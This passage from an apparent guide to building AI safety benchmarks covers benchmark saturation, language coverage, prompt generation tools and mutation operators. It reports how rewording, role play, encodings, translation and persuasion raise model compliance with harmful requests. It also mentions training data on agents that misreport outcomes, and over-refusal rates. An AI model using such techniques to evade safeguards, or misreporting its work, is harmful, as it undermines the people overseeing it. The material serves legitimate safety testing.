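AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank*, a Stanford collection of 92.1 million individual responses from 270 benchmarks, lists SORRY-Bench (Xie and colleagues) as saturated, but the entry doesn't define saturation. The entry contains 7,200 human-labelled responses from 31 models to 450 prompts, the number of prompts in the version of the benchmark that still included impersonation. These responses cover less than 3% of the possible combinations of model, prompt and wording. Eight of the 31 models got the same label on every prompt, so the data cannot rank them precisely.

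The label also fits some models better than others. Before the training by Barmina and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B still complied with 17.1% of the base prompts in their test. Refusing every prompt is also the wrong target for SORRY-Bench, because some of its classes, such as legal advice, cover requests that many developers permit.

Saturation can mean that models have learned to handle a harm, or that the prompts have become too easy to reveal remaining weaknesses. To tell which, a tester can add harder or more recent prompts about the same harm and see whether models fail. A saturated category no longer helps to choose between good models, but it can still reveal when a new model has got worse.

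The judge can also cause scores near the maximum. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that nearly every response to ForbiddenQuestions counted as unsafe. They then applied the same scorer to the prompts of four other benchmarks and again got rates near the maximum. They kept the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, which worked well with other scorers, and left its scorer out of their comparisons. Rescoring stored responses with a second judge takes much less work than replacing a category, so it makes sense to do that first.

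Individual prompts can be uninformative even if the benchmark as a whole is not saturated. Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for such prompts with a method from educational testing. In its common form, the method estimates the probability that a model passes an item as

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ the item's difficulty and $a$ its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger from weaker models. An item that every model passes, or every model fails, does nothing to separate them.

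Rivera, Shah and colleagues applied the method to 192 models' responses to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. Three broad abilities, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variation between models. Three tests of 25 questions each measured these abilities almost as well as the full set. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench ranked the models very similarly, so running both adds little to a ranking.

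That is a good reason to use fewer prompts when comparing models frequently, for example during training, but not a good reason to delete the other prompts from a benchmark. If every current model passes all the prompts about child abuse, those prompts don't help rank the models, but they are still needed to detect a future model that fails them.

### Missing languages and cultures

Most safety datasets test models only in English. Of the 144 that Röttger and colleagues catalogued up to December 2024, 113 are entirely in English and 10 entirely in Chinese. Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French have one single-language dataset each, and the other 16 combine English with one or more other languages. One of these 16 covers 106 languages through automatic translation. The other 143 datasets in the catalogue cover 31 languages in total.

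*Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026), a review that searched specifically for multilingual work, found more variety but a similar imbalance. It covers 43 papers published between June 2021 and June 2025. Their datasets include 111 languages, but a single dataset accounts for more than 100 of them. Chinese appears in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18, while Burmese, Nyanja and Tagalog appear once each. Almost 90% of the datasets include at least one language from the group with the most digital resources, and only 7.7% include one from the group with virtually none.

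Many of the studies relied entirely on machine translation of existing benchmarks. This is an easy way to test whether a model refuses the same request in another language, but the translated set covers only the harms chosen for the original. A translated set about American drugs, slurs and scams may contain nothing about those common in Albania. Krasnodębska and colleagues also found that papers name and define their harm categories so differently that merging the datasets is difficult.

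*AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) contains 2,951 prompts written directly in Albanian. They are short, averaging 8.7 tokens (words or parts of words), and imitate what ordinary users might type. The 11 categories include harmful family relationships and academic pressure as well as more usual ones such as violence and self-harm. Each category has between 200 and 395 prompts, and the normalised entropy is 0.99, compared with 0.80 for the BeaverTails labels.

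The dataset is almost perfectly balanced, but its prompts are in standard Albanian and do not systematically include slang or the two main dialects, Gheg and Tosk. Zaghouani and colleagues point out that people often express harmful ideas in these informal varieties, so the dataset may underestimate the risk. They report no results from models, so it is unclear how much the native prompts reveal that translated ones would miss.

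A tester can find such gaps by making a table with harm categories as rows and languages as columns, then counting the prompts in each cell. The tester should count translated prompts separately from those originally written in the language. SORRY-Bench would have entries in six columns, but five would contain only translations of the same 440 requests. A native speaker of each language can then read a sample from its column and note which local harms and ways of speaking are missing.

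### Coverage inside the model

The checks so far depend on lists of harms and languages that people have drawn up. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, measure coverage by how a model represents the prompts internally. As a language model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Their method uses these in three steps:

1. The tester runs 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over the categories of interest, through the model and records the hidden states from its middle layers. This is the calibration set.
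2. A statistical technique called principal component analysis finds the 64 directions along which these hidden states vary most. Some directions correspond to recognisable topics, such as weapons or harassment.
3. The tester runs the prompts under evaluation through the same model and measures how strongly each one activates each direction.

To calculate the activation $A_j$ of direction $v_j$, the tester takes the prompt's hidden state $h$, subtracts the calibration set's average hidden state $\bar{h}$, and measures how far the difference points along that direction:

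$$A_j = v_j \cdot (h - \bar{h})$$

Six criteria turn these activations into coverage scores. The simplest is the share of directions that at least one prompt activates above a set threshold. Two others also measure directions separately, and the remaining three measure combinations of directions. One of these three counts how many of 32 clusters of calibration prompts the test prompts fall into.

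A good coverage measure should rise when a tester adds new kinds of harmful request and hardly move when the additions are paraphrases or harmless prompts. Wei and colleagues tried all three on sets drawn from SORRY-Bench and from OR-Bench's toxic prompts, using three older open models with about 7 billion parameters each. They compared their method with earlier measures that count activity across all of a model's neurons. The table shows the average change in coverage:

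| Added prompts | SORRY-Bench, RACC | SORRY-Bench, neuron measures | OR-Bench, RACC | OR-Bench, neuron measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts from the same dataset | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Paraphrases | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |

The neuron measures rose most for harmless prompts, which makes them useless for this purpose. RACC ranked the additions correctly on both datasets. It was less successful at discounting paraphrases on OR-Bench, where they added about 60% as much coverage as new prompts did.

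In another test, Wei and colleagues kept the set at 100 OR-Bench prompts and varied the number of harm categories. RACC's combined score was 21% higher with five categories than with two, and 52% higher with ten, while the neuron measures barely changed. RACC can therefore detect a set that covers few categories without seeing the category labels of the prompts it evaluates.

It still depends on categories indirectly, because the tester has to choose the calibration prompts. When Wei and colleagues calibrated on two categories and tested on two others, coverage was 25% lower than when the categories matched. So a harm missing from the calibration set will count for less, however serious it is. Ten calibration prompts were too few for reliable results, but 20 mostly restored the expected pattern.

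RACC also requires access to hidden states, so outsiders cannot use it to test closed models such as Claude and GPT-6 Astra. For those, a tester could instead measure coverage of the safety claims in the developer's documentation. The largest model in the experiments had 13 billion parameters, so it is unknown how well the method works on much larger ones. RACC's scores also depend on how a particular model represents the prompts, so the same set may score differently with another model.

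High coverage does not guarantee that a prompt is a good safety test. In one case study, the prompt that added most to the score for pairs of directions was a question about how the model protects user data from hackers. It activated 24 directions at once, but a helpful answer would be safe.

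## Writing and generating prompts for thin categories

A thin category needs new requests, because rewording existing ones adds prompts without covering more of the harm. People can write the new requests or generate them with language models. Either way, they usually discard some candidates, and how they choose which to keep affects what the category tests.

### Writing to a quota or ranking candidates

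For SORRY-Bench, Xie and colleagues kept the usable prompts from the older datasets they had audited and wrote new requests until each class had ten. Only 26 of the 440 finished prompts, or 5.9%, are identical to a record in the older datasets. More may have come from those datasets, though, because the team phrased every base prompt as an instruction, and a question reworded as an instruction no longer matches its source exactly.

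A quota tends to spread prompts evenly across the taxonomy, regardless of how common the requests are or how difficult they are for models. The writers can make their ten requests about animal cruelty cover ten different acts, but they will miss any kind of cruelty that did not occur to them.

For SafeBench, Ying and colleagues instead ranked 1,000 generated requests per risk scenario and kept the top 100. They drew up the scenarios by asking ten widely used language models which kinds of request were most threatening, and combining the answers with company policies. Language models scored every request from 1 to 10 on three equally weighted criteria:

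- **Feasibility:** whether anyone could carry out or answer the request. A question about paralysing the world's power grid by mind control fails this test.
- **Harmfulness:** how much damage a helpful answer could do. "Should schools ban bullying?" touches on violence but is harmless.
- **Applicability:** whether the request suits a language model. Asking a model if it has watched adult films does not.

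This ranking favours requests that are realistic and openly harmful. A request that could pass as innocent would probably lose points for harmfulness, even if models handle it badly. The criteria don't reward variety, so the top 100 can include many variations on one idea. Quality can also differ between scenarios, since each one gets 100 requests however good its candidates were.

Because SafeBench is multimodal, every request also needed an image. A language model turned the request into an image description, an image generator drew the image, and a multimodal model described the result. If the two descriptions differed in meaning, the generator drew a new image using suggested changes.

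### How ASTRAL fills a grid

The tool that Ugarte and colleagues developed, ASTRAL, sets quotas for wording as well as for harm categories. It works in five steps:

1. The tester defines a grid of features. The published grid has the 14 harm categories of BeaverTails, six styles (slang, uncommon dialects, technical terms, role-play, misspellings and questions) and five types of persuasion (evidence, expert endorsement, authority endorsement, logical appeal and misrepresentation). These make 420 combinations, and three prompts for each give 1,260.
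2. For each combination, the generator, which uses GPT-3.5, retrieves examples of the harm category from a store that holds 20 per category.
3. The generator also receives three examples of the style and three of the type of persuasion, all from SORRY-Bench. It can search the web for recent news, and then writes the prompts.
4. ASTRAL sends each prompt to the model under test.
5. GPT-3.5 acts as the judge. It reads the response without the prompt, labels it safe, unsafe or unknown, and gives a reason.

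The resulting set is balanced, with 90 prompts for each category, 210 for each style and 252 for each type of persuasion.

Adding ten languages to this grid would turn its 420 combinations into 4,200. For large grids, ASTRAL can use pairwise sampling, which includes every pairing of two values from different features at least once. The published grid would then need 84 combinations (14 × 6, with the five types of persuasion used in rotation). However, a pairwise sample could miss a failure that occurs only when three particular values are combined, such as a drug request that uses both role-play and expert endorsement. Ugarte and colleagues used the full grid in their experiments.

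### What ASTRAL found

The team tested seven models, all now outdated, with three versions of the generator. The table covers three of the models and shows how many of the 1,260 prompts drew an unsafe response from each. Four of the figures are calculated from the team's published totals and percentages.

| Model | Retrieved examples only | Plus style and persuasion examples | Plus web search |
|---|---|---|---|
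| GPT-3.5 | 216 | 271 | 265 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20 | 21 | 54 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72 | 56 | 71 |

Ugarte and colleagues also ran 1,260 prompts from BeaverTails as a baseline. On five of the seven models, at least two versions of ASTRAL found more than twice as many failures as the baseline. On the other two, the best version found 31% more on Vicuna and 22% more on Llama 3. The version without web search found 56 failures on Llama 3, compared with 59 for the baseline.

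The style and persuasion examples increased failures most on Mistral, from 267 to 368. Web search hardly changed the total across the seven models (1,126 failures instead of 1,121) but more than doubled failures on Llama 2, which was 16 months old at the time. Ugarte and colleagues suggest that the older model was unfamiliar with recent topics. Role-play was the most effective style on most models, followed by technical terms, while the type of persuasion made little difference. The team ran each prompt only once and did not check the labels by hand.

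The baseline also had 90 prompts per category, so balance across harm categories cannot explain the gain. The styles, the retrieved examples and the newer topics could all have contributed. Some of the sampled BeaverTails prompts may also have been harmless, which could have made the baseline too easy.

The retrieved examples also make it harder to compare the models. All 280 were BeaverTails prompts that had already drawn an unsafe answer from GPT-3.5. The same model then wrote new prompts based on them, answered those prompts as one of the models under test, and judged the responses. GPT-3.5's high failure count is therefore partly a result of this design. Failures also rose on models that had no part in choosing the examples, so the prompts are effective on other models too, but they are not equally hard for every model.

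### Checking ASTRAL's judge

Ugarte and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 as the judge after comparing eight models on 353 safe and 353 unsafe responses they labelled by hand. Each model judged every response 20 times. On average, GPT-3.5 flagged 317.4 of the unsafe responses, missed 32.5 and wrongly flagged 8.55 safe ones. It gave no usable answer for the few that remained.

Precision is the share of flagged responses that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe responses that the judge flags:

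$$\text{precision} = \frac{317.4}{317.4+8.55} = 0.97 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{317.4}{317.4+32.5} = 0.91$$

The published table reverses these, giving a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.90. The counts for the other judges show the same pattern, so the column headings appear to be swapped. The mistake matters most for Llama Guard, a model built to detect unsafe text. According to the counts, 93% of the responses it flagged were unsafe, but it missed almost two thirds of the unsafe responses. Its published precision of 0.36 would mean that most of the responses it flagged were safe.

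All the responses in this test came from GPT-3.5, which may have made them easier for the same model to judge. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, retested GPT-3.5 as a judge on 1,000 pairs from BeaverTails. They report an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.76, compared with 0.94 from ASTRAL's counts. Part of the difference may come from BeaverTails' labels, on which annotators often disagreed. The best judge in the new test, GPT-4o-mini, reached only 0.79.

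### Later tests with ASTRAL

In January 2025, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues tested a beta version of o3-mini through OpenAI's early-access programme for safety researchers (*Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini*, 2025). They sent it 10,080 prompts, of which 3,780 came from the original experiments and 6,300 were new, 15 for each combination. They read every response that the judge had labelled unsafe or unknown and confirmed 87 as unsafe, or 0.9% of the total.

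The judge had flagged 122 responses as unsafe, of which 79 were confirmed, a precision of 65%. The other eight unsafe responses came from its "unknown" group. The drop from 97% precision in the original judge test is unsurprising, because half the responses in that test were unsafe. When very few responses are unsafe, even a low rate of false alarms can account for a large share of the flags.

Politics accounted for 33 of the 87 confirmed failures, animal abuse for 14, and terrorism and organised crime for 13. Of the 33 political failures, 29 came from the new prompts, many of which referred to events around Donald Trump's inauguration. This is some evidence for updating prompts, although people disagree about what makes a political answer unsafe. The researchers, who work in Spain, note that their culture may have influenced their labels, citing a response that argued for civilian gun use.

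OpenAI's interface rejected 4,491 of the prompts (45%) for violating its policies, and Arrieta and colleagues counted these as safe. The rejected prompts apparently never reached the model, so the results apply to the whole system. The absence of self-harm failures is therefore weak evidence of how o3-mini itself would have responded.

The same filter affects a comparison with the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, ran one set of ASTRAL prompts on both:

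| | o3-mini beta | DeepSeek-R1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 1,260 | 1,260 |
| Rejected for policy violations | 565 | None reported |
| Confirmed unsafe responses | 15 | 151 |
| Share of all prompts | 1.2% | 12.0% |

Excluding the rejected prompts raises o3-mini's failure rate to 2.2%, still far below DeepSeek-R1's. The rate might have been higher without the filter, since the rejected prompts were probably among the more openly harmful. DeepSeek-R1 failed at least three times in every category, most often on financial and property crime. Prompts in slang or dialect made up a third of the set but caused only 12 of DeepSeek-R1's 151 failures. Nobody reviewed the responses the judge labelled safe, so the true failure counts for both models may be higher.

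### Searching for failures

ASTRAL writes the same number of prompts for every combination, however the model responds. A search algorithm instead focuses on combinations like those where the model has already failed. STELLAR, a tool from Sorokin and colleagues, starts with 20 random combinations of features such as harm category, politeness and slang. A language model writes a prompt for each, and STELLAR tests the prompts. To get the next batch, it mixes and alters the features of the prompts that were best at making the model fail. This finds many failures, but they tend to resemble each other.

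Sorokin and colleagues therefore developed two versions that also reward variety. STELLAR-D keeps an archive of earlier failures and favours prompts that differ from them. It also uses random new prompts to replace some that did not cause a failure. STELLAR-DS draws several candidates for each replacement and takes the one least like those in the archive.

Each method had two hours per run on each of six models. To compare variety, Sorokin and colleagues pooled the failures from all methods, grouped similar ones into clusters, and drew samples of equal size from each method's failures. Coverage is the share of clusters that appear in a sample. Normalised entropy, the measure of balance introduced earlier, shows how evenly the sample is spread over the clusters.

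| Method | Average failures per run | Clusters covered | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| STELLAR | 207 | 50% | 0.75 |
| STELLAR-DS | 120 | 58% | 0.83 |
| STELLAR-D | 115 | 60% | 0.83 |
| Sampling of four-way combinations | 83 | 61% | 0.85 |
| ASTRAL | 82 | 48% | 0.80 |
| Random sampling | 77 | 65% | 0.87 |

Random sampling found the fewest failures, but they were the most varied. ASTRAL had the lowest coverage, perhaps because it used its original features, while the other methods could also vary features such as politeness and missing words. Because the comparison used equal samples, it doesn't reflect the larger number of failures STELLAR found. Together, STELLAR's 207 failures may well cover more clusters than the 77 from random sampling.

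Search suits a developer who wants to find and fix as many of one model's weaknesses as possible. It is less suitable for filling a benchmark, because it selects prompts that work against the model it runs on, which tends to make that model look worse than others. To use search for a thin category, a tester can hold the category constant, vary the other features, and run the search on several models left out of the final comparison.

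### Steering generation towards the gaps

A language model that generates prompts from only a few examples at a time cannot detect which harms the whole dataset lacks. *Data Advisor* (2024) addressed this with a loop in which a language model updates a summary of the harms covered so far, identifies one that is missing, and writes new prompts about it. For example, if the summary lists self-harm, violence and privacy, the model might add cyberbullying. The loop produced 10,000 training prompts.

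*Data Advisor* found that 84% of the summary updates were accurate and 75% of the suggested gaps were new. The share of new gaps fell from 77% in the first 500 rounds to 71% in the last 500. In the *Data Advisor* prompts, 91.8% of eight-word sequences were distinct, compared with less than 42% for Self-Instruct, a standard method without such guidance. That is partly because the instructions told the generator to avoid words from its examples, so the varied wording does not show that the requests themselves were equally varied.

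Three open models trained on these prompts, paired with safe answers, also gave safe responses more often than with Self-Instruct, on average by 10.1 percentage points on CatQA and 4.6 points on BeaverTails. These results concern training data, and variety that helps in training may be less useful in a test. Later suggestions included "conceptual discombobulation" and "moral dilemma inducing", which few testers would want as harm categories. The summary also lists harms without counting their prompts, so the loop is better at finding missing categories than thin ones.

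In SafetyFlow, a pipeline by Zhu and colleagues, one AI agent sorts the collected texts into categories, and another generates more texts for categories that have few. The second agent prompts models without safety training to write harmful text, and also adds harmful answers that models have given to malicious questions.

This generation step took 33.6 of the pipeline's 94 hours. Without it, the finished benchmark would have had 19,885 prompts instead of 23,446, and the gap between the safest and least safe models would have been 31.1 percentage points instead of 33.4. The largest of the seven dimensions still has seven times as many prompts as the smallest.

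The order of the steps is a likely reason for the uneven result. The agents fill the thin categories before they remove duplicates and prompts that models already handle safely. Without that last filter, the dataset would have had 69,436 prompts. A filter that removes two thirds of a dataset can easily undo the balancing, especially if models already handle some harms well. Counting again after the last filter, and generating more prompts for categories that were still thin, would probably have given a more even result.

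*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for reporting such additions, although it concerns training data for a monitor of AI agents, not safety prompts. It added 512 records of agents breaking a rule, each paired with a harmless record that is identical up to the decisive action, where a single detail differs, such as a permission or a recipient. Of the 512 pairs, 184 targeted categories with too few examples, and 328 targeted mistakes that the monitor was making. GPT-5.6 wrote and reviewed all the pairs.

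Gu and colleagues published each category's share of the rule-breaking records before and after the addition. These categories grew most:

| What the category describes | Growth in share |
|---|---|
| Agent misreports or leaves out an important outcome | 7.9 times |
| Agent loses track of the current state of its task | 3.6 times |
| Unsafe handling of an incident | 3.2 times |
| Pressure that comes from the agent's stored memory | 2.7 times |
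| Misleading claims about identity, facts or status | 2.1 times |
| Unjust treatment of a person or group | 2.0 times |
| Pressure that comes from another agent | 1.6 times |

The user's own request was the source of the pressure in a smaller share of cases. The monitor trained with the new records caught more violations and blocked less harmless work. However, growth factors can make a very small category look better covered than it is, since one that grows eightfold, from 0.2% to 1.6%, is still thin.

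Two categories, environmental harm and faulty or contradictory rules, remained almost empty. Gu and colleagues do not explain why, but their method suggests possible reasons. None of the 12 domains they used, such as finance and healthcare, deals mainly with the environment. Each new case also began with a policy that the agent had to follow, which left little room for cases where the policy was the problem. Filling gaps like these may require a different template rather than more output from the same one.

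### Choosing between human writers and models

Writing prompts by hand is manageable for a few thin categories. Bringing one SORRY-Bench class from ten prompts to 59, the number needed for a 95% chance of detecting a 5% failure rate, takes 49 new requests, which one person could write in a few days. Doing the same for all 44 classes takes 2,156, which makes generation much more attractive. SafetyFlow took four days, which Zhu and colleagues estimate is about a tenth of the time earlier datasets required. Their estimate excludes the work of building the pipeline, and only 60% of its complete runs succeeded.

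Neither method guarantees new requests. Human writers tend to choose the first examples that come to mind, and models often repeat ideas, as happened in *Data Advisor*. Web search gives a model access to recent events. A person who works with the harm, such as a fraud investigator or a crisis counsellor, may know about cases that have not reached the news.

Errors are the strongest reason to have people read generated prompts. ASTRAL was supposed to write unsafe prompts, but several of the samples that Ugarte and colleagues printed are harmless. One asks how communities can prevent cruelty to animals, and another asks how to discipline a child without abuse. A third, based on a web search, asks in slang about the 2024 US election and describes Trump as "leading" with 2% of the vote to Harris's 4%. A helpful answer to any of these would be safe. Such prompts fill a place in the grid and lower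 the failure rate, but they don't test whether the model refuses anything.

The tester can allow for errors and repeats when deciding how many prompts to generate. If a category is short of $s$ prompts, a share $v$ of the generated prompts is valid and a share $d$ of the valid ones is new, the number of candidates needed is

$$c = \frac{s}{v \times d}$$

If a category is 49 prompts short, 80% of candidates are valid and 75% of the valid ones are new, the tester needs 82 candidates. Reading them all takes an hour or two. A small trial batch for each category is enough to estimate the two percentages. If few candidates are usable, or if only a specialist can tell whether a request is realistic, it is probably quicker for a specialist to write the prompts.

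## Multiplying prompts with paraphrase and mutation operators

Once a category has enough different requests, a tester can reword them to find out whether a model's response depends on the phrasing. A mutation operator is a rule for turning a seed prompt into a variant, for example by putting it into the past tense. By applying nine operators to 100 seeds, a tester can produce 900 variants with little work.

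### What the operators change

The table applies common operators to one harmless seed, "How do I remove a red wine stain from a white shirt?"

| What changes | Operator | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence form | Question to instruction | Explain how to remove a red wine stain from a white shirt. |
| Tense | Past | How did people remove red wine stains from white shirts? |
| Tense | Future | How will people remove red wine stains from white shirts? |
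| Spelling | Misspelling | How do I remvoe a red wien stain from a white shirt? |
| Register | Slang | Got red all over my white tee, how do I get it out? |
| Register | Technical terms | Which treatment removes anthocyanin pigment from white cotton fabric? |
| Framing | Role play | You run a dry cleaner's. A customer brings in a white shirt with a red wine stain. What do you do? |
| Framing | Expert endorsement | Textile experts say that everyone should know this. How do I remove a red wine stain from a white shirt? |
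| Language | Translation | Comment enlever une tache de vin rouge d'une chemise blanche ? |

SORRY-Bench also has four encoding operators: ASCII, Caesar, Morse and Atbash.

Most of these operators largely preserve the content of the request. Framing operators add content, such as a role or a reason to answer. They test how a model handles pressure as well as wording, so it makes sense to report their results separately. Any operator can change the request by accident, so a tester has to check the variants before using them.

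Each operator in WalledEval takes one prompt and returns one variant, regardless of the model under test. The tester can therefore create the variants once and send the same set to every model.

Creating prompt variants can be difficult, because a language model with safety training may refuse to reword a harmful prompt or may tone it down. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, mostly avoided this by using machine translation and a rule-based program, which never refuse, for three of their four operators. If a generator refuses, the categories with the most serious harms will probably lose the most variants, and these categories often have few prompts already.

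### WalledEval's nine operators

Gupta and colleagues applied nine operators to 200 HarmBench prompts to produce 1,800 variants. The operators rephrase a prompt, alter its sentence structure, change its style, shorten it, insert meaningless characters, misspell sensitive words, translate it into Chinese, or put it into the past or future tense. For the 450 XSTest prompts, they left out rephrasing because it did not preserve the prompts' meaning, and the other eight operators produced 3,600 variants.

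The team tested 20 models in 2024, all now outdated. The HarmBench score is the share of safe responses. For XSTest, the team used a multiple-choice question to ask the models whether they would answer each prompt, instead of having them answer it. The XSTest score is the share of correct choices across the safe and unsafe prompts combined.

| Model | HarmBench, original | HarmBench, variants | XSTest, original | XSTest, variants |
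|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.00% | 88.67% | 91.78% | 76.03% |
| Qwen 2 0.5B | 94.00% | 84.72% | 49.33% | 48.31% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100.00% | 99.33% | 64.44% | 75.64% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 63.50% | 75.11% | 91.11% | 69.25% |
| Mistral Large | 74.50% | 87.28% | 82.89% | 77.92% |
| Average of all 20 models | 91.2% | 89.2% | 71.6% | 64.5% |

Eighteen of the 20 models gave a smaller share of safe responses to the HarmBench variants than to the originals, but the average fell by only two percentage points. The other two, Mistral 7B and Mistral Large, gave a considerably larger share. Llama 3.1 70B led Mistral Large by 22.5 points on the original prompts but by only 1.4 points on the variants, so how much safer it looks depends heavily on which set is used.

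Gupta and colleagues report a single score for all nine operators, so it is unclear which operators caused these changes. A higher score also does not necessarily indicate better safety training, because a model that misunderstands a garbled or translated prompt may give a harmless but useless answer.

On XSTest, 17 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants. The combined score does not show whether a model refused more safe prompts or accepted more unsafe ones.

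### SORRY-Bench's 20 operators and a newer test

SORRY-Bench uses 20 operators to produce 8,800 prompt variants: six writing styles, five persuasion techniques, four encodings and five languages. GPT-4 wrote the style and persuasion variants, and Google Translate produced the translations. To limit computation, Xie and colleagues tested the variants on only eight of their 56 models.

In 2026, Barmina and colleagues tested 19 of the operators, all except the question form, on the much newer Qwen3.5-27B. Before any fine-tuning and without a system prompt, the model complied with 17.1% of the 403 original prompts they kept.

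| Operators | Change in compliance across the eight older models, in percentage points | Compliance of Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Question form | −13 to +2 | Not tested |
| Slang | −11 to +12 | 21.8% |
| Uncommon dialects | −4 to +14 | Only in the average |
| Technical terms | +8 to +19 | Only in the average |
| Misspellings | −2 to +12 | Only in the average |
| Role play | −4 to +30 | 16.1% |
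| Five persuasion techniques | 0 to +67 | 30.8% to 59.3% |
| Chinese and French | −3 to +15 | 16.9% and 15.6% |
| Malayalam and Tamil | −58 to +56 | 29.5% and 34.7% |
| Four encodings | −68 to +16 | 0.5% to 16.4% |

Persuasion changed the results most consistently. GPT-4o, for example, complied with 30% of the base prompts but 95% of the variants that misrepresented who was asking or why. Technical terms were the only writing style that raised compliance in all eight models. Role play had little effect on some models but a large effect on others, such as Mistral 7B, whose compliance rose by 30 points.

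Encodings mostly lowered compliance because the models could not read the request. They often replied with nonsense, which Xie and colleagues counted as refusal. Translations into Malayalam and Tamil caused the same problem for three older models with a poor command of these languages, which complied far less than in English. GPT-3.5, two Llama 3 models and Gemma complied far more than in English, and GPT-4o hardly changed. A low failure rate on such variants is therefore evidence of safety only if the model can answer harmless questions in the same form.

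Persuasion was also the most effective type of operator on Qwen3.5-27B. The model complied with an average of 45.2% of the variants from the five persuasion techniques and about 18.3% from the other 14 operators, which is close to the 17.1% for the original wording. The average across all 19 operators was 25.4%, but a benchmark with more persuasion operators would make the same model look much less safe. Publishing the result for each operator avoids this problem, just as publishing category scores does for harms.

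Barmina and colleagues also repeated the test with two system prompts, a generic one ("You are a helpful assistant") and a detailed one that asked for psychologically supportive refusals.

| System prompt | Compliance, original wording | Compliance, average of 19 operators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 25.4% |
| Generic | 13.2% | 25.4% |
| Supportive refusals | 13.6% | 19.0% |

The two system prompts seem about equally useful on the original wording, and only testing on the variants showed that the generic one gave no protection against rewording. Results were similar for a second model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which complied with 17.9% of the original prompts and 26.9% of the variants.

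### Effects on individual requests

Rewording prompts can change the responses to many individual requests while average failure rates stay about the same. Zhou and colleagues examined this with 370 harmful prompts from HarmBench and AdvBench, each in five wordings: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They sent every version to five models and used the same judge throughout.

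They compared each of the four rewordings with the original on each model, making 20 comparisons. Only six showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests, and in five of these the rewording made the model safer. In the sixth, GPT-4o-mini's failure rate rose from 7.6% to 13.5% in Chinese. The tests could detect only fairly large effects, so smaller ones may exist.

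Different requests failed in different wordings, however. The share of requests that drew an unsafe response in at least one wording was much higher than the failure rate for the original wording:

| Model | Unsafe in the original wording | Unsafe in at least one of five wordings | Safe in the original, unsafe in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 16.8% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 12.4% | 7.0% |
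| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 25.1% | 6.2% |

Chance alone does not explain the new failures. Zhou and colleagues sent each original prompt five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 at temperature 0, the setting with the least random variation. The wording of the responses often changed, but no safe response became unsafe.

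Gemini 2.5 Pro fails on 14.9% of the requests in their original wording. Its average failure rate over the five wordings is lower, at 10.2%, but it fails on 27.8% of the requests in at least one wording. This last figure can only rise as a tester adds wordings, so it is not directly comparable between benchmarks with different numbers of variants per seed.

On average, testing one wording of each request identified 53% of the requests that failed in at least one of the five wordings, and testing three identified 85%. Three of the four operators relied on the same translation software and none used persuasion, so with a more varied set, testers would probably need more wordings to reach the same share.

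Rewording also affects over-refusal. Zhou and colleagues ran the 250 safe prompts of XSTest through the same process. For between 6% and 18% of these prompts, the models answered the original but refused at least one rewording. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) presents a dataset of about 10,000 prompts for studying this, with five paraphrases of each harmless seed. The paraphrases change words or register, or soften or harden key terms. If a model answers four of them and refuses the fifth, the tester can see which change caused the refusal.

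### Why variants do not fix an imbalance

Applying nine operators to every prompt in the earlier dataset of 900 fraud prompts and 100 self-harm prompts gives 8,100 fraud variants and 900 self-harm variants. The dataset is nine times as large, but fraud still makes up 90% of it, so the ratio, the normalised entropy and the weights in a pooled average are unchanged.

The tester could instead apply the nine operators only to the self-harm seeds and use the variants in place of the seeds:

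| | Fraud | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Rows at the start | 900 | 100 |
| Rows after applying nine operators to both | 8,100 | 900 |
| Rows after applying nine operators to self-harm only | 900 | 900 |
| Distinct requests in every case | 900 | 100 |

The last version has the same number of rows for each harm, so its pooled average weights the two harms equally. But the tester could have got the same weighting without any variants by averaging the two category scores. The variants also don't fill gaps in topic coverage, so if the 100 seeds never mention eating disorders, the 900 variants won't either.

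Rewording every self-harm prompt but no fraud prompts makes the two categories harder to compare. If the operators include persuasion, the model may fail more often on self-harm merely because those prompts are more persuasive. A fair comparison needs the same operators in every category, with category averages to correct for unequal numbers of prompts.

### How much information the variants add

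The effective sample size, used earlier for duplicate prompts, also applies to variants, because results from the same seed are usually correlated. To derive it, suppose there are $n$ rows, with $m$ variants of each seed. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single result (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe), and let $r$ be the correlation between two results from the same seed. The average result for one seed then has the variance

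$$\text{Var}(\bar{y}_{\text{seed}}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1+(m-1)r\right]$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the variants' own variation, and the second from the correlation between them. Averaging over $n/m$ independent seeds divides this variance by $n/m$:

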